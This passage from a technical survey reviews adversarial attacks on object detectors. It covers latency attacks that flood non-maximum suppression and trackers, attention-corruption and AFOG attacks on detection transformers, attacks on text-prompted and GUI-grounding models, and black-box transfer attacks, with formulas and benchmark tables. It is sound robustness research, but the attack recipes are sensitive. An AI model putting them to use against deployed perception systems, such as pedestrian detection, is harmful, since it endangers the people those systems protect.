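Shapira and colleagues describe the worst-case running time of NMS as factorial in the number of boxes, but it is quadratic, because the comparisons add up as in the example above. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, approximate the time as

$$T = s\left(|C|^2 + |B||C|\right)$$

where $|C|$ is now the number of candidates entering NMS, $|B|$ is the number that survive, and $s$ depends on the hardware. Since $|B|$ cannot exceed $|C|$, keeping every box at most doubles the time. Common GPU code computes the overlap of every pair whether or not it later deletes the boxes.

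To test whether shrinking the boxes adds delay, Chen and colleagues varied the IoU threshold on attacked images. The median time was 200 ms with a threshold of 0, which removes nearly all the boxes, and 245 ms with a threshold of 1, which removes none. Shrinking the boxes therefore adds little delay, although Shapira and colleagues measured some increase at similar candidate counts.

Overload drops the size and overlap terms and only raises the candidates' confidence. It also divides the image into a grid and gives less weight to cells that are already crowded or where it fails to create more objects. It processed 16 images in about three minutes, while Daedalus took 145 minutes to process ten.

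On an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for embedded systems, the median time for YOLOv5s rose from 16.4 to 217.8 ms. About 24,000 of a possible 25,200 candidates entered NMS. The next table gives average times from a separate test of the whole processing pipeline.

| Hardware | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms |
| A10 | 14 ms | 52 ms |
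| A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms |

Even if only a quarter of the images were attacked, the Jetson's frame rate fell from 43.5 to 12.3 per second.

Newer attacks still face a trade-off between delay and concealment. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) describes a universal attack that learns where real objects usually appear and places phantoms elsewhere. Its strongest version raised YOLOv5s's total time from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. With a version that preserved 64% of them, the total time was 24 ms on an RTX 3090.

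### Is the delay still a practical threat?

*Latency NMS Attacks*, a 2025 re-evaluation, tests Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and a successor to Phantom Sponges on 15 YOLO models and concludes that these attacks have very limited practical effect. Gu, Gao and colleagues examine its evidence in detail and accept only part of that conclusion.

YOLOv5 can pass about 25,000 candidate boxes to NMS, but YOLOv8 can pass only about 8,000, which require roughly a tenth as many pairwise comparisons. With NMS running on a CPU, an attack could delay YOLOv5 by two seconds but YOLOv8 by less than half a second. On a GPU, no attack could produce enough boxes to make NMS exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 ms. These timings come from running NMS on artificial sets of boxes, not from running every attack on every device.

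Part of the disagreement is about the deadline. In Chen and colleagues' test, the attacked A100 took 54 ms per image, well within a 100 ms deadline but too slow for 30 frames per second (33 ms per image). The Jetson took 230 ms, which exceeds even the 100 ms deadline, so the result for GPUs may not hold for every embedded device or version of NMS.

The re-evaluation also found that lowering the maximum number of output boxes from 300 to 10 reduced the output under attack to only 6 to 8 boxes. This does not show that NMS ran faster, because in the widely used Ultralytics code that limit (`max_det`) applies after NMS has processed all the candidates. A separate limit (`max_nms`) applies before NMS, but its default of 30,000 is more candidates than either model can produce. The four attacks' original tests had also set `max_det` to 30,000, so neither limit constrained the attacks.

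### Choosing a cap

A cap that protects NMS has to limit the candidates that enter it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, model the time available for NMS as

$$\alpha\frac{|C|^2}{S} + \beta\frac{|C|}{B} < T - T_{net}$$

Here $S$ is the speed of the IoU calculation, $B$ is the bandwidth between GPU and CPU, $T$ is the deadline and $T_{net}$ is the time the network needs. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from measurements. Solving for the largest safe number of candidates gives

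$$|C|_{max} = \frac{S}{2\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2}{B^2} + \frac{4\alpha}{S}(T - T_{net})} - \frac{\beta}{B}\right)$$

(The published solution has a minus sign inside the root and omits the last term, so a longer deadline would allow fewer boxes.)

In Chen and colleagues' median result on the Jetson, 24,000 candidates added about 201 ms. If the delay grows with the square of the count, just under 7,000 candidates would roughly use up the 17 ms that remain for each frame at 30 frames per second. Clean driving images produced only 80 candidates on average in Shapira and colleagues' tests, so a cap far below 7,000 would seldom affect them, though crowd counting needs a higher cap than driving.

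A cap on the number of boxes limits processing time but can discard real detections. If enough phantom boxes score higher than a pedestrian's box, they fill the cap and the pedestrian goes undetected. Phantom Sponges' loss stops raising a candidate's confidence once it reaches 0.25, so a confident real detection should still rank near the top. Daedalus and Overload keep raising the scores, so they are more likely to displace real detections. A time limit can also lose detections, because stopping NMS early can leave the system with none for that frame.

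Faster hardware helps less than its computing power suggests. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the bottleneck was calculating overlaps on Jetson devices, but moving data between the GPU and CPU on desktop cards. They instead trained detectors to resist phantoms, mainly in the background, where the attacks create them most easily. On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second.

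### Without NMS, the delay moves to the tracker

Detectors without NMS, such as YOLO26 with its default head, take the same time however many objects they report. But many systems pass the detections to a tracker, which matches them to objects from earlier frames. With $M$ tracked objects and $N$ new detections, the tracker considers up to $M \times N$ pairs.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attack this step. Their perturbation raises

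$$\sum_i w_i + \lambda\left(\mathrm{Var}_w(b_x) + \mathrm{Var}_w(b_y)\right), \qquad w_i = \sigma\left(50(c_i - 0.25)\right)$$

The first term is a smooth count of the detections above the threshold. The second spreads their centres $(b_x, b_y)$ across the image so that the tracker treats them as separate objects. A variant for RT-DETR, a detection transformer, raises the confidence of each prediction individually.

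The table shows the combined time for the detector and the ByteTrack tracker on a Jetson AGX Orin, relative to clean images. The perturbations were universal. A frame missed its deadline if it took more than 33 ms.

| Detector | Budget 8/255 | Deadlines missed | Budget 32/255 | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| YOLO26-n | 1.18× | 0% | 3.10× | 0% |
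| RT-DETR-l | 1.09× | 0% | 1.90× | 26% |

The detectors' own running times changed by no more than 1%. With this tracker, the delay was harmless at 8/255 and became serious only at a much larger perturbation. A slower tracker, OC-SORT, took 13.54 times as long with YOLOv10 at 32/255 and missed every deadline.

Capping the number of detections that reach the tracker reduces the delay, but the cap has to be close to the normal number of objects. For YOLO26, a cap of ten lowered the slowdown at 8/255 from 1.17× to 1.10× and kept 95% of the detections on clean images. A cap of five lowered it to 1.03× but kept only 67%. Phantoms can also build up despite a cap, because the tracker keeps unmatched objects for several frames. Gu, Gao and colleagues report that SlowTrack, an earlier attack on trackers, still worked when the system accepted at most 500 detections per frame.

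## Attacking detection transformers

Detection transformers such as DETR have no region proposals, dense objectness map or NMS, so attacks on those parts don't apply. An attacker can still use the detector's loss, including losses that training applies inside the network, or target the network's attention.

### What is left to attack

DETR processes an image in four steps:

1. A convolutional backbone turns the image into a grid of features. Each grid position becomes a token, a list of numbers that describes that part of the image.
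2. The encoder, a stack of six attention layers, updates each token with information from the others.
3. The decoder starts with 100 learned "object queries", and each one collects information from the encoder's tokens.
4. Each object query outputs a box and a set of class probabilities, which include "no object".

To make an object vanish, the attacker raises the "no object" probability of the queries that could detect it, which are far fewer than the thousands of candidates in YOLOv3.

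DETR's training loss pairs each real object with a single query, and an attack that raises this loss has to account for the pairs changing. Suppose query 17 detects a pedestrian and the attack suppresses it, after which query 42 detects the pedestrian instead. If the attack keeps the original pairs, query 42's detection counts as a false positive in the loss, so the attack can raise the loss by strengthening that detection. Recomputing the pairs at every step avoids this. A vanishing attack with an empty target list doesn't have this problem because it has no objects to pair.

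Training also applies the loss to the output of every decoder layer, not only the last. An attacker can use these intermediate losses too.

Some members of the family bring back what DETR removed. DETA, for example, uses NMS again, so a tester should check the particular model.

### Global and deformable attention

In DETR's encoder, every token reads from every other token. The tokens it reads from are called keys. For token $t$ and key $s$, the layer computes a score $z_{ts}$, a weight $a_{ts}$ and an output $o_t$:

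$$z_{ts} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{tj}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_s a_{ts} v_s$$

The vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ come from the tokens' features, and $d$ is the length of $q$ and $k$. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each layer has several "heads", which do this in parallel with different scores.

Deformable DETR and DINO use deformable attention, which takes less compute than comparing every token with every other token. From each token, the model predicts a few positions to read from and a weight for each position.

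The difference between global and deformable attention matters for patch attacks. Under global attention, a single visible patch can draw attention away from objects across the whole image. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) is an example of this work. Under deformable attention, most tokens never attend to the patch, which limits its effect. A perturbation spread over the whole image avoids this limitation.

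### Attacks designed for classifiers already work

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, a preprint that appeared in a journal in 2026, adapted three classifier attacks to DETR by using only its class predictions. On COCO, the version with a ResNet-50 backbone (DETR-R50) has a clean mAP of 42.0%. FGSM, with a budget of about 25/255, left 18.8%. PGD did more damage with a smaller budget, leaving 7.0% after ten steps within 10/255. (The paper lists this PGD run under "ε = 0.1", but that is the step size.)

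They also designed an attack specifically for DETR. It takes one small step along the gradient of the class loss, summed over all decoder layers. It then spends up to 200 steps lowering

$$\omega_1\|x_{adv}-x\|_2^2 + \omega_2\, c\, f(x_{adv}) - \omega_3\sum_k J_{box}^{k} - \omega_4\sum_k J_{IoU}^{k}$$

Here $f$ is a margin between class scores, taken from the Carlini–Wagner attack, and $c$ and the $\omega$ values are weights. $J_{box}^k$ and $J_{IoU}^k$ are the box errors at decoder layer $k$, and the sums include the final output. The image $x$ already contains the first step, so the size penalty does not count that step.

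The table compares this attack with the stronger of the two PGD runs. "DC5" marks versions whose backbone produces a finer feature grid.

| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, PGD | COCO, DETR-specific | KITTI, PGD | KITTI, DETR-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.0% | 7.0% | 8.4% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| DETR-R50-DC5 | 43.3% | 7.3% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
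| DETR-R101-DC5 | 44.9% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 6.5% |

The special attack was stronger on two models on COCO and weaker on all four models on KITTI, a set of driving images. Nazeri and colleagues argue that its perturbations are less visible, but they support this with sample images rather than measurements of perturbation size. They also did not run the attack without the intermediate losses, so it is unclear whether those losses help.

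In their pictures of the encoder's attention, the highlighted area covers the whole object on a clean image but shrinks under attack. None of these attacks targeted attention, so the change was a side effect.

### AFOG learns where to change the image

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, introduced AFOG, a version of PGD that also learns how much each part of the image should change. The attacked image is

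$$x_{adv} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}(x + A \odot P)$$

where $P$ is the perturbation, $A$ is a map of weights, $\odot$ multiplies value by value, and $\Pi$ clips the result to the budget. The "attention" in AFOG's full name refers to this map, which belongs to the attacker and is separate from the detector's attention.

1. Run the detector on the clean image and treat its predictions as true.
2. Set every weight in $A$ to 1 and fill $P$ with random values within the budget.
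3. Compute the sum of the box and class losses for the attacked image.
4. Update $P$ by the sign of its gradient, as in PGD, and $A$ by its normalised gradient times 0.1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times.

If a value in $P$ is 3/255, a weight of 2 raises the change to 6/255 and a weight of 0.5 lowers it to 1.5/255. The map cannot push any value past the budget, so it mainly decides which values get there first. (The paper's equations add the updates, but its pseudocode subtracts them, so a reimplementation should check that the loss moves in the intended direction.)

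Yahn and colleagues attacked twelve detection transformers on COCO with a budget of 8/255. AFOG reduced their mAP to between 3.8% and 25.6%. The learned map accounted for only part of the drop, improving the attack by 15.1% on average and by at most 30.6%. The largest improvement was on a DINO detector with an InternImage backbone, which fell from a clean score of 56.9% to 7.3%. If the 30.6% is relative to the score without the map, the same attack without the map would have left about 10.5%.

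The attack's goal mattered more for the detectors that seemed most robust. AFOG left DETA with a score of 25.6% and AlignDETR, which has a modified training loss, with 18.1%. AFOG-V, a vanishing variant that uses an empty target list, left them with 3.7% and 1.6%. It beat AFOG on every model except DETR-R50, where AFOG-V left 4.5% and AFOG left 4.1%. A third variant, AFOG-F, creates false detections by treating even the detector's least confident clean predictions as certain, and it left scores between 1.4% and 11.3%.

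When the general attack failed, the detector usually still detected the main subject of the picture. In one example, the map gave a distant person so much weight that false detections clustered there, and the main subject was still detected. In another, the map missed a fire hydrant entirely. Ten iterations took 1.5 seconds per image on DETR-R50 but 54 seconds on a detector whose EVA backbone brings it to over a billion parameters.

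AFOG also works on convolutional detectors. On PASCAL VOC, it reduced Faster R-CNN to 2.4%, close to TOG's 2.6%, though TOG was stronger on YOLOv3 (0.6% against AFOG's 2.3%). AFOG's success on transformers is therefore not evidence that they have a weakness that other detectors lack.

### Attacking the attention scores directly

Yahn and colleagues also saw the encoder's attention break down during successful attacks. A token on an elephant, for instance, gradually lost its connection to the rest of the animal. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, published in August, made this breakdown the goal. Their attack ignores the detector's output once it has located the objects:

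1. Run the detector on the clean image and select the tokens inside every box with a confidence above 0.5.
2. Save these tokens' attention scores in the last encoder layer, and turn each token's row of scores into a corrupted target row.
3. Use PGD to bring the scores of the perturbed image close to the target rows.

For $n_h$ heads, a set $\mathcal{O}$ of selected tokens and $S$ keys, the attack minimises

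$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{n_h|\mathcal{O}|S}\sum_{m=1}^{n_h}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(z_{ts}^{(m)}(x+\delta) - z_{ts}^{*(m)}\right)^2$$

where $z^{(m)}$ are the scores in head $m$ and $z^{*(m)}$ are the targets, which stay fixed throughout.

An example with four keys illustrates the four kinds of target. Suppose a token on a car door has attention scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for the rest of the car, the road, a building and the sky. The softmax gives the rest of the car 83% of the weight.

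| Target | What happens to the row | Scores | Weights after the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean row | Nothing | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.83, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 |
| Dispersion | Every score becomes 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Re-ranking | Each score is subtracted from the highest | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.24, 0.66 |
| Permutation | The scores change places at random | 1, 4, 0, 2 | 0.04, 0.83, 0.02, 0.11 |
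| Peak-suppression | The lowest score becomes the highest, and all others become the lowest | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.95 |

Re-ranking makes the car-door token draw most of its context from the sky, while dispersion makes every object token, including the car door's, draw context equally from all parts of the image.

The attack targets the attention scores rather than the weights because the softmax weakens the gradient. The derivative of a weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is about 0.001 when 800 keys have equal weight. When Jayasundara and colleagues targeted the weights, dispersion left DETR-R50 with 7.96% mAP, compared with 0.97% when they targeted the scores.

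Their main tests used COCO, a perturbation budget of 8/255, and ten iterations with a step size of 2/255. The mAP here is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Perturbation | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 56.8% |
| Random noise | 39.9% | 56.2% |
| AFOG | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Dispersion | 0.97% | 4.73% |
| Re-ranking | 1.28% | 1.44% |
| Permutation | 2.58% | 9.22% |
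| Peak-suppression | 2.48% | 1.59% |

DINO-Swin-L uses deformable attention, so the attack changes the weights on the few positions that each token attends to. The attack's objective does not target the positions themselves. This may be why dispersion is weaker on this model, since an equally weighted average of a few well-chosen positions can still be informative.

Attacking the last encoder layer worked best on DETR-R50. Attacking any single earlier layer left between 2.57% and 7.36%. Attacking all six together left 1.03%, no better than attacking the last alone.

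The experiment by Jayasundara and colleagues does not isolate attention, though they conclude that the weakness lies there because four different targets all caused a collapse. A perturbation can change the attention scores only by changing the backbone's features, which also supply the values $v$ that the tokens receive. Distorting the features can ruin a detector by itself, as OSFD did in the tests of Winter and colleagues. A cleaner test would replace the attention rows inside the model and leave the image unchanged.

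### How large is the improvement over AFOG?

On DETR-R50, the attack by Jayasundara and colleagues clearly outperforms AFOG. They report that it beat AFOG's full-strength result even with a quarter of the budget or half the iterations. On DINO detectors, which attack is stronger depends on the backbone and the version of AFOG. The next table uses dispersion for every model and adds AFOG-V from the earlier paper, which Jayasundara and colleagues left out.

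| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 0.97% |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 0.93% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 4.18% |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.98% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 4.73% |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 5.75% |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 4.12% |
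| DINO, EVA | 62.1% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 11.56% |

Dispersion was marginally weaker than AFOG with the ConvNeXt backbone and only slightly stronger with EVA. AFOG-V beat it on all six DINO detectors. Re-ranking beats AFOG-V on DINO-Swin-L, but the comparison is 1.44% against 2.4% rather than 1.44% against 7.3%. The vanishing attack is also worth running when testing a DINO model, since it needs no access to the attention layers.

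The other baselines in the August paper are even weaker evidence of which attack is best. Jayasundara and colleagues took the figures from the AFOG paper, which had collected many of them from earlier work. The stated perturbation budgets range from about 10/255 to 20/255, and the iteration counts from 10 to more than 3,000. Several attacks, including DAG, computed their perturbations on a different model, so the detectors' high scores after these attacks (50.7% for the Swin detector after DAG) measure how well the perturbations transfer between models.

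### When the user supplies the class names

Grounding DINO extends DINO to accept a text phrase, much as SAM3 does, and draws boxes around the matching objects. As *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) explains, the phrase helps to select the decoder's queries, and the classification loss compares each predicted object with the words of the prompt. (The attack in that paper plants a backdoor through prompt tuning, so it is not a perturbation of an otherwise normal model's input.)

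When a detector has an open list of classes, the effect of an attack depends on what the user asks for. If an attack makes a dog look like a cat to the detector, a user who asks for "dog" finds nothing, as in a vanishing attack. A user who asks for "cat" gets a false detection, and one who asks for "animal" may notice no change. An attacker who wants to hide the dog must also hide it from searches for "puppy" and "brown dog on the left", usually without knowing which phrase the user will choose.

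If the deployed system always uses the same prompt, the list of classes is effectively closed again and the ordinary goals apply. Otherwise, the perturbation has to work across prompts. Wang and colleagues measured how much prompt variety helps in their universal attack on SAM3, which returns boxes as well as masks. Increasing the number of phrases per training image from one to four lowered the average mask precision under attack from 46.0% to 18.7%. Swapping phrases between images weakened the attack, raising the figure to 27.7%, so the phrases also need to match the image. The full attack reduced average box precision from 60.4% to 17.8% at 8/255.

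The attack was trained only on phrases for objects that were present in the image. Wang and colleagues treat making SAM3 find an absent object as a separate goal, because the same loss does not suit it. A test that uses only phrases for visible objects would miss cases where SAM3 finds an object that isn't there.

AdvPCS, the attack by Zhou and colleagues that trains on the hardest paraphrases, reduced SAM3's mIoU with text prompts from 87.54% to 0.07% at 10/255. The test used still images from the dataset that supplied the training data. *Proxy-Embedding as an Adversarial Teacher* (2025) provides a useful check for models that segment an object from a description. It computes the perturbation with one description of each object and tests it with others.

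An attacker who doesn't know the prompt can also attack only the image encoder. *VEAttack* (2025) does this with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 100 iterations. ReCLIP uses the CLIP image encoder to find the object a phrase describes, and the attack lowered its accuracy on one set of phrases from 48.2% to 27.1%. The attack requires no text, but the attacker cannot choose which objects disappear.

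An attacker who knows the prompt has more control if the loss combines image and text. *基于视觉-文本损失的开放词汇检测大模型对抗样本生成方法* attacked the text-prompted detector YOLO-World and added a loss for the layers that merge image and text. The attack can lower confidence or move boxes, and it reduced mAP to below 5%. It penalises large perturbations but does not cap them, so the result does not show how the detector would perform under a fixed budget of 8/255.

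Some text-prompted models return a place to click on a computer screen. An attacker may care more about choosing where the click lands than about hiding a button. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (2025) implements this targeted attack with 100 steps of PGD at 16/255. Because the models write their answer as text, the attack lowers the usual language-model loss for the attacker's chosen coordinates. It needs access to the full model, whereas the untargeted version needs only the image encoder.

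## Attacking without the model's gradients

A black-box attacker can transfer a perturbation from a surrogate model, or query the target with many slightly different images and keep the changes that make its output worse. Some attacks combine the two.

A query to a detector returns many boxes and scores, so the attacker can see a pedestrian's score fall from 0.92 to 0.90 before the box disappears. But the output usually omits the candidates that NMS or the confidence threshold removed, including the one that may replace the top box when the attack removes it. Multiple outputs also make some errors easier to notice, such as a car relabelled as a boat when the detector still finds a traffic light and a bus beside it.

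### What queries cost

Estimating the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would take about 1.8 million queries for a colour image of 1000×600 pixels, so query attacks change many values together. The 2021 Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA) perturbs rectangles at critical points around the objects to reduce the overlap between predicted and true boxes. According to Winter and colleagues, this placement also helps prevent a slightly worse detection from appearing near the attacked region.

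Nguyen and colleagues report that several earlier studies allowed 5,000 to 100,000 queries per image. At ten queries per second, attacking one image would take between 8 minutes and almost 3 hours, and the operator might notice thousands of nearly identical uploads. They also point out that PRFA requires knowledge of the detector's architecture, so it is not a pure black-box attack.

Starting from a perturbation transferred from a surrogate model can make the search easier. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) uses this approach in its GARSDC attack. Starting perturbations generated on Faster R-CNN worked best on two other detectors after about 20 iterations, and further iterations overfitted them to Faster R-CNN. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore cannot assume that more iterations will make the attack stronger, as a white-box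 tester usually can.

### UEA trains a generator to scramble features

Different detectors often share a backbone, so attacking the backbone's features as well as the final class scores can improve transfer. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to do this. Their Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA) produces a new perturbation for each image in a single pass.

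The generator learns from four losses. One comes from a second network that tries to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, and another penalises large changes. DAG's class loss makes Faster R-CNN mislabel its proposals, and a feature loss scrambles two layers of the backbone:

$$L_{Fea} = \sum_m \left\|A_m \odot (X_m - R_m)\right\|_2$$

$X_m$ holds the features of the attacked image at layer $m$, and $R_m$ is a fixed set of random features. Lowering the loss brings $X_m$ closer to $R_m$. The weights $A_m$ concentrate the attack on objects. To compute them, UEA adds up the scores of the region proposals that cover each pixel and divides by the total number of proposals.

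Wei and colleagues trained UEA on Faster R-CNN and tested it on SSD300, which has no region proposals. On PASCAL VOC, DAG and UEA both reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 70% to 5%. On SSD300, DAG reduced mAP only from 68% to 64%, while UEA reduced it to 20%. UEA took 0.01 seconds per image and DAG took 9.3.

Both detectors used the VGG16 backbone, however, so the test shows transfer between detection methods but not between backbones.

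Detectors also resize images differently, which can destroy a fine pattern. Chow and colleagues found that perturbations from UEA and TOG survived resizing better than those from DAG and R-AP. Resizing had an extreme effect on AFOG, the attack on transformers. When Winter and colleagues used AFOG on DETR with changes of up to 30/255, mAP was 13.2% on images kept at the size AFOG had attacked, but rose to 66.6% when they resized the images to their original dimensions.

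### OSFD suppresses the object and strengthens its surroundings

UEA pushes features towards random values. OSFD, or object-aware significant feature distortion, instead weakens the strong features on an object and strengthens the weak ones around it. Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, maximise

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\left(F_{ij}(T(x+\delta)) - k\,F_{ij}(x)\right)^2$$

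where $F_{ij}$ is feature $j$ at stage $i$ of the backbone, $N_i$ is the number of features at that stage, $k$ is 3, and $T$ is a random transformation of the attacked image.

Suppose a feature on a dog has the value 2 in the clean image, so the reference value is 6. The squared difference starts at 16 and rises to 36 if the attack pushes the feature down to 0. Beside the dog, the clean feature and the reference are both 0. If $T$ rotates the image slightly, part of the dog moves there and the feature becomes, say, 0.5. The attack can then raise the loss by making that feature larger, which encourages false boxes next to the dog.

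With $k=1$, the reference would equal the clean feature and the loss would not favour suppressing that feature. An older attack, NRDM, is essentially the $k=1$ version. When both attacks used YOLOv3 as the surrogate and the same random resizing, NRDM reduced the average mAP of the seven other detectors from about 64% on clean images to 27.2%, while OSFD reduced it to 15.0%.

OSFD's full transformation, which combines rotation by up to 7 degrees, resizing and blur, lowered the average further, to 11.8%. In a separate test with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, the average was 3.9% with the transformation and 19.5% without it. Random transformations therefore seem to prevent much of the overfitting that limited GARSDC's starting perturbation to about 20. The OSFD tests used 2,000 VOC images, a budget of 5/255 and 200 steps.

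### CAA makes the wrong label fit the scene

Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, developed CAA to let the attacker choose the new label, which UEA and OSFD do not allow. CAA uses statistics on which objects occur together, their sizes and their relative positions.

To make a detector label a car as a boat, for example, the attack can also make it label nearby objects as things often found with boats. Nguyen and colleagues call these "helper objects". The false label then fits the rest of the scene. Cai and colleagues report success rates up to 20 percentage points higher than those of earlier attacks on unseen detectors.

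The context can also help evade a defence that checks for implausible combinations of objects. ZQA, a related attack, uses success rates estimated in advance to choose plausible labels that are also likely to transfer. It never queries the target to check the result.

CAA computes its perturbation on several surrogates at once. For $M$ surrogates, it minimises

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m L_{adv}(x+\delta, y; \Theta_m), \qquad \alpha_m > 0, \quad \sum_m \alpha_m = 1$$

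where $L_{adv}$ is the attack loss, $\Theta_m$ are the weights of surrogate $m$, and $\alpha_m$ sets that surrogate's influence.

### EBAD uses queries to reweight the surrogates

The best values of $\alpha_m$ depend on the model under attack. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, adjust them to the victim:

1. Normalise the surrogates' weights. Otherwise, a model whose loss is numerically 20 times as large as another's can decide the direction of almost every pixel change.
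2. Compute a perturbation on the weighted ensemble.
3. Query the victim with the attacked image and measure its loss for the attacker's chosen output.
4. Change the weights in response, compute a new perturbation, and repeat until the victim makes the intended error.

When EBAD uses two surrogates whose weights add up to 1, it searches over only one number instead of more than a million pixel values, so it can work with far fewer queries than PRFA. However, it can only find perturbations that its surrogates' gradients can produce. EBAD also applies to segmentation, and one perturbation can fool several detectors and segmentation models at once.

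Winter and colleagues classify EBAD as grey-box because it uses the victim model's loss. An ordinary detection service does not return the loss, so an attacker might have to approximate it from the returned boxes and scores.

Nguyen and colleagues found that more queries did not make EBAD more damaging. With Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and a perturbation limit of 10/255, EBAD reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by 23.6% with one query and 22.6% with ten. This is not a fair test of the reweighting, because Faster R-CNN was both victim and surrogate, and EBAD is designed to produce a chosen label rather than the largest drop in mAP.

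When Nguyen and colleagues added SSD and FCOS to their ensemble of surrogates, the attack became more effective on DETR, which was not in the ensemble. The drop rose from 16.6% to 25.5%.

### One benchmark for four attacks

Winter and colleagues compared CAA, EBAD, OSFD and Phantom Sponges on seven COCO-trained detectors from MMDetection, a widely used code library. They used test images from PASCAL VOC 2007 and counted a prediction as correct only if its IoU reached 0.5.

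They left out TOG because its perturbations did not transfer even between two implementations of YOLOv3. TOG's untargeted attack reduced mAP to 1.9% on the implementation that produced the perturbations, but only to 59.5% on MMDetection's version, which scored 75.8% on clean images. They also left out AFOG because of the resizing problem, and found no recent vanishing attack with available code.

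The table gives the percentage of clean mAP that each attack removed. An asterisk marks a detector used to compute the perturbation. CAA and EBAD used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and the EBAD column is for the version that queried YOLOv3.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
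| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0* |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* | 10.9 |
| YOLOX-l | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
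| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

OSFD transferred best by a wide margin, even though its largest change was 7/255 and EBAD's limit was 30/255. OSFD took 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA. Phantom Sponges is at a disadvantage in this table because it is universal and tries to preserve the real detections.

EBAD was also at a disadvantage because it queried only YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN, so it never adjusted its weights to DETR, YOLOX or DINO. The small drops on those detectors measure how well a fixed perturbation transfers, not what EBAD could achieve by querying them.

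### Do transformers resist transferred attacks?

Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. Their table supports this for DINO, but not for transformers in general.

Attacks made with convolutional surrogates can also work on detectors that use transformers. With such surrogates, OSFD removed 89.5–93.4% of the mAP of DETR, which has a transformer encoder and decoder, and 77.6–85.5% of the mAP of a Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone. Under CAA and EBAD, YOLOX, which is convolutional, lost less of its mAP than DETR or the Mask R-CNN.

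Unlike the others, DINO never served as a surrogate, and it also has the largest Swin backbone and the highest clean score. When the surrogate was Mask R-CNN, which also has a Swin backbone, OSFD's damage to DINO rose to 40.2%. That lowers DINO's mAP from 89.6% to about 54%, so it is hard to say the attack failed to transfer. White-box attacks reduce the mAP of a DINO detector with the same type of backbone to almost zero, so DINO's resistance here depends partly on which models the attacker can access.

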